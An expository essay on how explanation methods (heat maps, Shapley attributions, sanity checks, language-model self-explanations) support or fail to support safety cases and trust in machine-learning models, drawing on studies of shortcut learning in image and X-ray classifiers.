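Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small patches in each part of the picture and adds them up with learned weights. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The two models recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is high when a model gives its highest scores to the pictures that contain horses.

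Relevance maps showed that the two models worked differently. On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag also worked in the test.

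When they then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag did not change the network's classification.

Recognising this fault took no special expertise, because anyone knows that a copyright notice is not part of a horse. Yet nobody had reported the tags in almost a decade, and Lapuschkin and colleagues doubt that anyone would have without such maps.

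The scores did contain a hint, however. The older model reached 80 per cent for horses but only 42 to 60 per cent for birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep, which might have led someone to ask why horses were so much easier. Testing on photographs from another source would probably also have lowered the horse score, but without showing why.

### Chest X-rays and their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) questioned these results because the teams had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore also distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

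To recreate this situation, the researchers combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, which supplied the positive cases. Their second dataset contained 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

On new X-rays from the same sources as the training data, the networks had an AUC above 0.99. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76. They describe this as losing half of the performance, which makes sense if measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. Simpler models had the same problem. Training on the Valencian data gave no better results, even though its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region.

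Testing at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify it. Saliency maps made with Expected Gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and laterality markers, which are the letters on an X-ray that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the X-rays.

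In a second analysis, the researchers trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs in the images, but often also changed the markers and edges. The altered X-rays reliably reversed the detectors' predictions.

Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about one in two. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the probability more than swapping the markers did. This result comes from a single pair of X-rays, but it shows directly that the markers can change the prediction, which the maps could only suggest.

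DeGrave and Janizek were training as both doctors and computer scientists, according to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). They knew where radiologists look for signs of COVID-19, so they could tell that a highlighted diaphragm was suspicious. They also knew where the data came from and had suspected shortcuts before they made any maps.

Testing at other hospitals does not find every shortcut, though. A network can often recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women in both datasets had the disease, a network could use sex as a cue and still perform well at a new hospital. Some differences in how positive and negative patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

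Their audit covered reconstructions of published designs, because research teams usually publish instructions for building a model rather than the trained model. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they built and checked hundreds of variants to allow for differences between the reconstructions and the originals. According to the Allen School, at least one of the published models had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

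### Finding a fault and finding none

An explanation map that highlights a tag in the corner of a horse photo is only a reason to suspect a fault in the classifier. If pasting the tag onto a photo of a sports car makes the classifier label it a horse, the fault is established, whether or not the map was accurate. In a safety case, this is a confirmed defeater, and the engineers have to act on it.

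When a search finds no fault, there is nothing comparable to confirm, and the result is only as reliable as the search. In the horse study, for example, Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the neural network's relevance maps for all 20 classes of object and saw nothing like the older model's reliance on tags. But the network needed square pictures, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane.

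The researchers found this fault only with a program that shrinks the maps to a common size, sorts them into clusters and flags the most distinct clusters for a person. Changing how they extended the pictures then strongly affected the network's output. Before the clustering, an engineer could have cited the maps in good faith as evidence that the network relied on the objects themselves.

Maps can also miss some types of fault. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray equipment, can act as shortcuts to a COVID-19 diagnosis. These are properties of the whole image, so a network that relied on them could still produce a map centred on the lungs. In Bassi and Attux's *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the highlighted areas matched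 those that radiologists consider important, but results on internal and external data still suggested bias in the dataset.

Some authors nevertheless find a sensible map reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, credits COVID-19 imaging systems with "excellent interpretability" because they highlight lesions, and concludes that they give clinicians reliable support.

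A short calculation shows how much a clean search is worth. Let d be the probability that the search would find a flaw if the model had one, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing,

odds of a flaw = odds before the search × (1 − d)

Take the earlier detector that is either sound or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 pictures, with both possibilities equally likely at first. The detection rates in this table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements:

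| Chance that the search would find a flaw (d) | Chance of a flaw after finding none | Clean tests still needed to be 95% sure there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 50% | 29,400 |
| 20% | 44% | 27,200 |
| 50% | 33% | 22,500 |
| 90% | 9% | 6,400 |
| 95% | 5% | 0 |

If a search that would miss half of all flaws finds nothing, it can replace less than a quarter of the testing. A search would have to find about nine flaws in ten to replace most of the testing. But if any of these searches finds a flaw, the system certainly has one, even if the search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

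The last column also assumes that the tests can trigger the flaw. X-rays from the training sources hardly ever exposed the COVID-19 networks' reliance on markers, so testing on more of them would have done little to reduce the odds of a flaw. The safety case would then depend on the search, or on tests with data from other sources.

Reading more maps helps only with flaws that maps can show. If each of ten maps had an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing a flaw, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of them revealed it. If the flaw is reliance on image contrast, all ten could fail to reveal it for the same reason. A different kind of check, such as testing on data from another hospital, is then more useful than an eleventh map. Houben and colleagues similarly conclude that most safety measures for neural networks address only one weakness, so a complete safety argument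 will often need several.

Faults can go unnoticed even in a transparent model, because a person still has to recognise them. The 1990s project had readable rules and logistic regression, but its researchers still overlooked the suspicious patterns involving lung disease and chest pain. Caruana (2017) asked in a talk what other bad patterns the rules had missed. By 2022, his list of suspicious patterns also included one involving a history of heart disease.

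Engineers cannot estimate d from the published cases, because researchers write papers about the faults they find and nobody knows how many similar searches missed a fault. Estimating d requires experiments in which researchers plant known faults in models and count how many of those faults people find.

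## Whether an explanation is true to the model

Researchers pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car, and the classifier then classified the picture as a horse. This proved that the tag mattered, whether or not their heat map was accurate. A safety case that relies only on a heat map to show that a detector responds to people rather than the road around them has no such proof, so the map is evidence about the detector only if it reflects what the detector computes.

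### Matching the outputs and matching the workings

Fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness", is easiest to measure when the explanation is a simple model that imitates an opaque one. Engineers run both models on the same inputs and count how often their outputs match. A decision tree that gives the same answer as a detector on 97 per cent of pictures has a fidelity of 97 per cent by this measure.

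Two models can give the same outputs but work differently. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from American courts, where judges use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that age and criminal history correlate with race. A linear model of COMPAS could therefore use race as a stand-in for age and criminal history even if COMPAS does not use race.

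A safety case needs the workings to match, because it makes claims about places where such correlations may no longer hold.

### One detector, three attributions

A toy detector with two inputs shows how hard this is to establish. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains the outline of a body and 0 if it does not, let x₂ be 1 if the picture contains the white stripes of a crossing, and let

f = x₁ · x₂

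The detector reports a pedestrian when f is 1, so it misses everyone who is not on a crossing. For a person on a crossing, both inputs and the output are 1. A feature attribution has to divide that output of 1 between the outline and the stripes.

Shapley attribution borrows a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players. It starts from a reference picture, called the baseline, switches the inputs one at a time to their values in the real picture, and records how much each switch raises the output. The result can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. With two inputs, the score for the outline is

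φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v is the output when the listed inputs have their real values and the others have their baseline values. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, calculates or approximates these scores.

| Baseline | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Outline's score | Stripes' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road without stripes (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
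| Empty crossing (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person on a road without stripes (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The row with an empty crossing as the baseline explains why the detector reported someone here when it reports nobody on an empty crossing, and the outline is the whole answer. But an engineer who reads the stripes' score of 0 as "the detector does not use stripes" might approve a car that cannot detect people on ordinary roads without stripes.

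The danger remains when the software chooses the baselines. SHAP usually takes them from the training data. If every training picture shows a crossing, x₂ is 1 in all of them, and the stripes score 0 for every pedestrian. The lack of pictures without a crossing, which made the detector dangerous, then also hides the fault.

When inputs are correlated, the method's designer must also choose how it fills in a missing input. It can ignore the other inputs, which may create impossible pictures, or use values that normally accompany the known inputs. The second option can give a high score to something the model never uses. For example, a lowered kerb could score highly because it usually appears with stripes, even if the model uses only the stripes.

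*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many failures and disagreements of these methods to five such choices, including the baseline and the meaning of a missing input. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In a safety case, these choices belong in the argument. The engineers could record the baseline as context for the claim and explain why it suits the hazard, so that an assessor could object to using an empty crossing as the baseline.

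### Measures of fidelity that disagree

An attribution is a list of scores, so engineers cannot count how often it agrees with the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three measures that researchers use instead.

The first, infidelity, treats the scores as a prediction. If someone removes certain inputs, the output should fall by the sum of their scores. Write φ for the scores and I for the change to the picture x:

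infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Lower values are better. The table applies this measure to the toy detector, where removing an input means changing it from 1 to 0. It compares the Shapley scores from the first baseline with the gradient, which is 1 for each input at this point.

| Removed from the picture | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by Shapley (0.5, 0.5) | Fall predicted by the gradient (1, 1) |
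|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stripes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An explanation's measured fidelity depends on which changes the tester makes to the inputs. If the tester removes one input at a time, the gradient has perfect fidelity and the Shapley scores do not. If the tester removes both inputs together, the Shapley scores have perfect fidelity and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two.

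The other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, suit explanations that only name the important inputs. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the named inputs and deletes the rest, and the output should hardly fall. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester deletes the named inputs, and the output should fall a long way. An explanation of the toy detector that names only the outline gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness, because the output is 0 without the outline, and the worst possible score for sufficiency, because the output is also 0 with the outline alone.

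Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think the requirement that an explanation be "faithful" is incomplete until people decide which changes to the input count, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They applied this idea to the letters in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The purpose of the letters justified some of the choices in one bank's procedure but left others open.

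For a pedestrian detector, the hazard can largely determine which change to the picture to test. If the car will drive on roads without stripes, the relevant test is to remove the stripes. The edited picture must still look like a road. A grey patch where the stripes were may confuse the network only because its training pictures contained no such patches.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

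An explanation that is at all faithful to a network has to change when the network changes substantially. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

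Plain gradients passed both tests. Grad-CAM, which Willers and colleagues suggested for car perception and which works from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed both. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the input. As the researchers scrambled the network's layers, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. A crisp outline of a pedestrian may therefore show where the edges are in the photograph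 without revealing anything about the pedestrian detector.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images used. It tried guided backpropagation on images built for the purpose, each containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The method highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites such shortcomings and uses the test only alongside other checks.

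Some developers now publish the result with their maps. *FedXCrop* (2026), a system for detecting crop diseases, includes a check on 40 pictures from its apple classes. The figures are rank correlations between the maps before and after scrambling, so a value near 0 means that the map depends on what the network learned:

| Scrambled layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
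| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad makes a map by averaging the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. Its map highlighted diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but it stayed largely the same when the classifier's weights were random. The developers therefore advise caution about its higher score. Failing such a test is a strong defeater for any claim that rests on the map. A map that passes depends on the weights but can still misrepresent the network.

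### Cues that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other pictures made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if each cue had this effect less than 10 per cent of the time.

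When the pictures contained the tag, the defective models' maps highlighted it, but so did the sound models' maps. The table gives the similarity of each map to an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, defective model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
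| Hands, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, defective model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use the tag than when it did. A highlighted tag is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone has tested the model by adding or removing the tag. The earlier calculation of the value of a clean search assumed no false alarms, but these maps would produce many.

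The tag is harder to find for an engineer who does not suspect it, because she may look only at pictures without it, where no map can highlight it. A second kind of explanation, concept activation, measures how strongly the model responds to a concept that the user names, so it cannot reveal a concept nobody thought of. Even when the researchers looked for the blurred background, they had difficulty detecting it with the attribution and concept methods.

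The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among those who had not been warned about false cues, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have created some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and one of the three kinds also lowered the rating of a sound model to 3. Among those who had been warned, only the people who saw concept activation rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2.

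A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explainer do this. Recent work relies less on a person noticing something odd in a map. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes superficial patterns, and writes each one as a rule that a computer can check. Later steps test whether the classifier relies on these patterns. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches the links between concepts inside an image network, without human labelling, and reports false cues for classes such as freight cars and hummingbirds.

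*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports how often its search for shortcuts succeeded. The researchers built five false cues into sound recordings, and their models learned four of them. The search identified three of the four precisely and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but four successes out of four show only that the search finds more than 47 per cent of such faults, with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The researchers also chose the cues themselves, and real faults may be harder to hear.

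### Explanations that contradict each other

An engineer might use several explanation methods to guard against a bad explanation, but the methods can contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used several methods and 21 had often found contradictions between them. They mostly compared which inputs the methods ranked as most important, the order of those inputs, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

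The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank the facts in opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words.

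For pictures, how closely the explanation methods agreed depended on how they divided the image. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a SHAP method when both scored whole patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

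Contradictory explanations can all be correct, as the three attributions of the toy detector were for their baselines. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to inputs that act in combination and inputs that are correlated, and looks for regions of the input space where these effects are small. For the toy detector, this would mean separating pictures with stripes from pictures without them. With stripes, f = x₁, and every reasonable method gives all the credit to the outline. Without stripes, f = 0 whatever the outline, which makes the detector's fault easy to see.

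Another response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the network so that they agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. This gives an engineer a single answer, but the agreement is weaker evidence that the explanation is true to the model, because the network was trained to produce it. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but notes that agreement does not prove the pattern correct. Methods that share a poor baseline can all make the same mistake.

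Explanations can disagree because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of model whose predictions agreed, and found that their attributions could still differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof that when two inputs are highly correlated, a ranking that always puts one above the other cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs. Suppose two sensors measure a patient's oxygen, and one training run produces a model that relies more on the first sensor, while another produces an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the other, so it would not be stable. A hospital uses one particular model, so it can give up stability and keep fidelity, but its engineers must then repeat the explanation each time they retrain.

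### Questions an attribution cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's own function.

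The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness then fixes the score as f(x) − f(baseline), whatever happens in between. Take a baseline of 0, a patient with x = 1, and three possible models:

- f(x) = x
- f(x) = min(2x, 1)
- f(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x)

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so x scores 1 in each. If x rises slightly above 1, the first model's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls. Nobody who sees only the score can tell which model they have. A neural network can represent any of them.

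Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. Consider any test that uses only the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to an input. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all sensitive models, that the test detects the dependence, and let specificity be the lowest probability, over all insensitive models, that it clears the input. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, so attributions might still work on the models that training actually produces. The team checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and using attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the input at all. They found the true answers by running the networks on slightly changed inputs. SHAP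 and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete but gives correct results for questions about very small changes. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. These properties matter less to an engineer than whether the method answers her question.

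Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and an engineer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by 1 per cent. Under their formula, the probability of detecting such an effect with n random trials is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92 per cent for five trials. If ten inputs change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90 per cent, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

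The method works best when the engineer already suspects a specific problem. To test whether the detector relies on a crossing's stripes, she can edit them out of 3,000 varied pictures of people on crossings. If the detector still finds every person, the 3/p rule supports the claim that removing the stripes causes a miss in fewer than one such picture in 1,000. A heat map could have led her to suspect the stripes, but the argument would not need to include it.

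### Using a transparent model instead

Rudin would avoid the problem by using transparent models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, people cannot tell whether it is wrong about the case in front of them. They also have two models to check instead of one. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency maps of a dog photograph look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the maps cannot explain why the network would choose either label.

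The first part of the argument goes too far, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. "The detector never reports a person where there are no stripes" is exactly true of the toy detector, even though it leaves out what happens on a crossing. It is also the fact a safety engineer most needs. Such a statement is hard to prove about a real network, and Rudin's objections are stronger there.

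Rudin calls it a myth that transparent models are necessarily less accurate than opaque ones. She often finds no significant difference between them on tables of data with meaningful inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent when the data were held constant, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. She also reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

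The pneumonia charts support Rudin, since they nearly matched the best neural networks. The ventilator network had a much larger lead over logistic regression, but the size of that lead is uncertain, and the team did not try similar readable charts. She objects to comparing modern networks with much older transparent methods, as this study did. Images are a harder case for transparent models. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but the concept bottleneck for traffic signs lost some. A safety case should therefore report a serious attempt at a transparent model for the task in question, and treat any extra errors as reducing safety.

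### Guarantees and validation

Some explanations come with a proof. One kind gives a set of input values that fixes the output, whatever values the other inputs take. In the hospital score, for example, a patient who is 70 and breathing rapidly has two points, which guarantees a call to the doctor at any blood pressure. For an image network, the proof would have to cover every possible combination of values for the remaining pixels. Most of these combinations would look like noise, so the set might have to include nearly the whole picture.

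*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee that works with any attribution method. It concerns how often the prediction stays the same when someone adds randomly chosen inputs to those the explanation selected. Sampling can estimate this rate for a network of any size. By a standard statistical bound, 185 independent trials put the estimate within ten percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. Stability is only part of fidelity, because an explanation that selected the entire picture would be perfectly stable without showing which parts mattered to the prediction.

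Engineers can also treat an explanation method as a measuring instrument and validate it for one task. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, catalogues dozens of measures for evaluating explanations, including the scrambling test. In a safety case, though, the method is used to find faults, so the most relevant trial is to plant faults in copies of the model, mix these with sound copies, and have engineers search them all without knowing which contain faults. If they find all of 29 independently planted faults, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the search finds at least nine in ten faults of that kind, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That was about the detection rate at which a search that found no faults began to replace most of the testing. The claim covers only the kinds of fault they planted, and engineers should report the number of false alarms with it.

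### When a language model explains itself

A language model can give its reasons in plain words, which seems easier to check than a heat map. Reasons written after the answer are a post-hoc explanation. They come from the same network, but nothing in the procedure ties them to the calculation that produced the answer. If the model writes its reasoning first, it processes that text while producing the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result, though it may still omit something that mattered.

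A hospital's language model might be given a patient's notes that include a remark that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia. The model writes about the fever and the cough and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. If deleting the remark changes the diagnosis, the written reasoning left out a cause. This is the same kind of check as removing the stripes from a road, and it also depends on someone suspecting that the remark influenced the result.

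Automatic measures of whether such explanations are faithful are not yet consistent. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to explanations by four language models for about 310 commonsense questions:

| Model | Share of explanations on which the two measures disagree |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 52% |
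| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 36% |

Two coin tosses would disagree half the time. The models are old, but a newer model would not remove the problem, because it lies at least partly in the measures. A developer who reported only one measure could reach a very different verdict from one who reported the other.

Researchers also look for reasons inside the network, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. If one of these features responded to remarks by senior doctors, engineers could check whether it was active during the diagnosis and test the effect of suppressing it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders show promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly if the false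 cue is simple. They often fail on inputs unlike the training data, and detecting false cues remains a significant challenge for current methods.

Developers of language models also report limits to what they can learn by monitoring written reasoning, so finding nothing worrying in that reasoning is only weak evidence, as it is with heat maps.

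## The argument that explanation justifies trust

Developers often offer explanations to increase people's trust in a model, but more trust is not always safer. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automatic systems, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped. An explanation improves safety only if it brings people's trust closer to what the system can do, which can mean reducing that trust.

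### Trust, reliance and good grounds

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on the system's output. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a nurse may follow an alarm she distrusts because hospital rules require it, and a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

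In Lee and See's terms, trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. It has good resolution when it changes as those capabilities change, so that a doctor trusts a tool much less for patients on whom it performs much worse. It is specific when it applies to a particular function. For example, a driver may trust a car to stay in its lane but not to detect cyclists.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition about where the trust comes from. They treat all trust in a model as trust in a "contract", something specific the model is supposed to do, such as making correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's ability to keep the contract. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model's predictions because it has a high-quality interface. If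 the predictions got worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted even if the predictions happen to be good.

Some heat maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network they were meant to explain. An engineer who trusted a detector because of such a map would have the same reason to trust it after it had been scrambled, so the map does not justify that trust.

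Justified trust must both rest on good grounds and match what the system can do. A doctor who trusts an accurate tool because it has an attractive screen has no good grounds. A doctor who trusts a tool because of a careful trial has reasonable grounds, but if the trial happened to include mostly easy cases, her trust may exceed what the tool can do.

### The assessor and the operator

An assessor who approves an X-ray tool for a hospital makes one decision for all its future patients and may have months to study the evidence, while a doctor who uses the tool decides about one patient, often in minutes. If the tool is right for 95 patients in 100, that may be enough for the assessor, but the doctor needs to know whether her patient is one of the other five. She cannot learn this from the overall figure, and she may not learn it from an explanation of the whole model either, though such an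 explanation suits the assessor.

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where a person runs a risk, so the assessor may not need to trust the tool in their sense. An expert who doesn't depend on a model can still check whether it reasons properly, and the expert's opinion can give other people grounds to trust it. A passenger in a driverless car has probably never read its safety case, so her trust in the car is partly trust in whoever assessed it.

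### The argument in three premises

The argument that an explanation makes trust better justified needs three premises:

1. The explanation is true to the model.
2. The reasons it gives are grounds for expecting correct behaviour in cases nobody has tested.
3. The person who receives it grasps those reasons and adjusts their trust to fit them.

If all three hold, the explanation makes the person's trust better justified. For example, suppose an assessor understands that a pedestrian detector responds to the outline of a body, regardless of what is on the ground. The assessor can then apply test results from zebra crossings to roads without stripes.

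The first premise often fails, because many explanations do not match what the model computes. The second can fail even when an explanation is accurate. If a detector relies on the shape of people's legs, knowing this gives the assessor a reason to doubt that it will find a wheelchair user with a blanket over her knees. The third premise is about people, so only experiments can show how often it holds.

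Jacovi and colleagues describe a similar kind of trust, which they call intrinsic trust. A user gains it by understanding the model's true reasoning and finding that it matches their own idea of good reasoning for the task. A user who has no such idea cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. For example, someone with no medical training could follow every branch of a small decision tree for reading retinal scans without knowing whether any of the branches made medical sense.

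A model can match the user's idea of good reasoning without meeting the second premise, because that idea may be wrong. Intensive-care doctors would approve of a model that relied on the usual signs that a patient can come off a ventilator, yet many patients who show these signs still fail to wean. An assessor therefore has to ask both whether the model's reasons look familiar and whether they predict well where the hospital will use the model.

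### Trust that falls and trust without grounds

An explanation that satisfies all three premises can lower trust. An assessor who learns that a detector reports people only where there are stripes is justified in distrusting it and should refuse to approve it for roads without stripes.

It can also raise trust in some outputs and lower it in others. Take an X-ray tool that is right for 90 per cent of a hospital's patients. An explanation shows that it depends on a sharp outline of the diaphragm, which is often blurred when staff X-ray a patient in bed. The hospital checks its records and finds the following (the figures are invented):

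| | Patients | Tool wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 800 | 16 | 98% |
| In bed | 200 | 84 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

Suppose the doctors have time to recheck 200 patients, and that a recheck always finds the error. They can expect to correct 20 of the 100 errors if they choose patients at random, but 84 if they choose the patients in bed. Their average trust in the tool can stay at 90 per cent throughout while the resolution of that trust improves, so a survey that measured only whether the explanation had increased their trust would miss the benefit.

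Jacovi and colleagues make the same point with a credit-scoring model that does no better than chance overall. If an explanation shows the kinds of case in which the model is usually right, a loan officer can trust it in those cases and ignore it in the rest. Testing each group separately would show the same differences, but somebody has to think of the groups first. In the X-ray example, that idea came from the explanation and was confirmed by the hospital's records.

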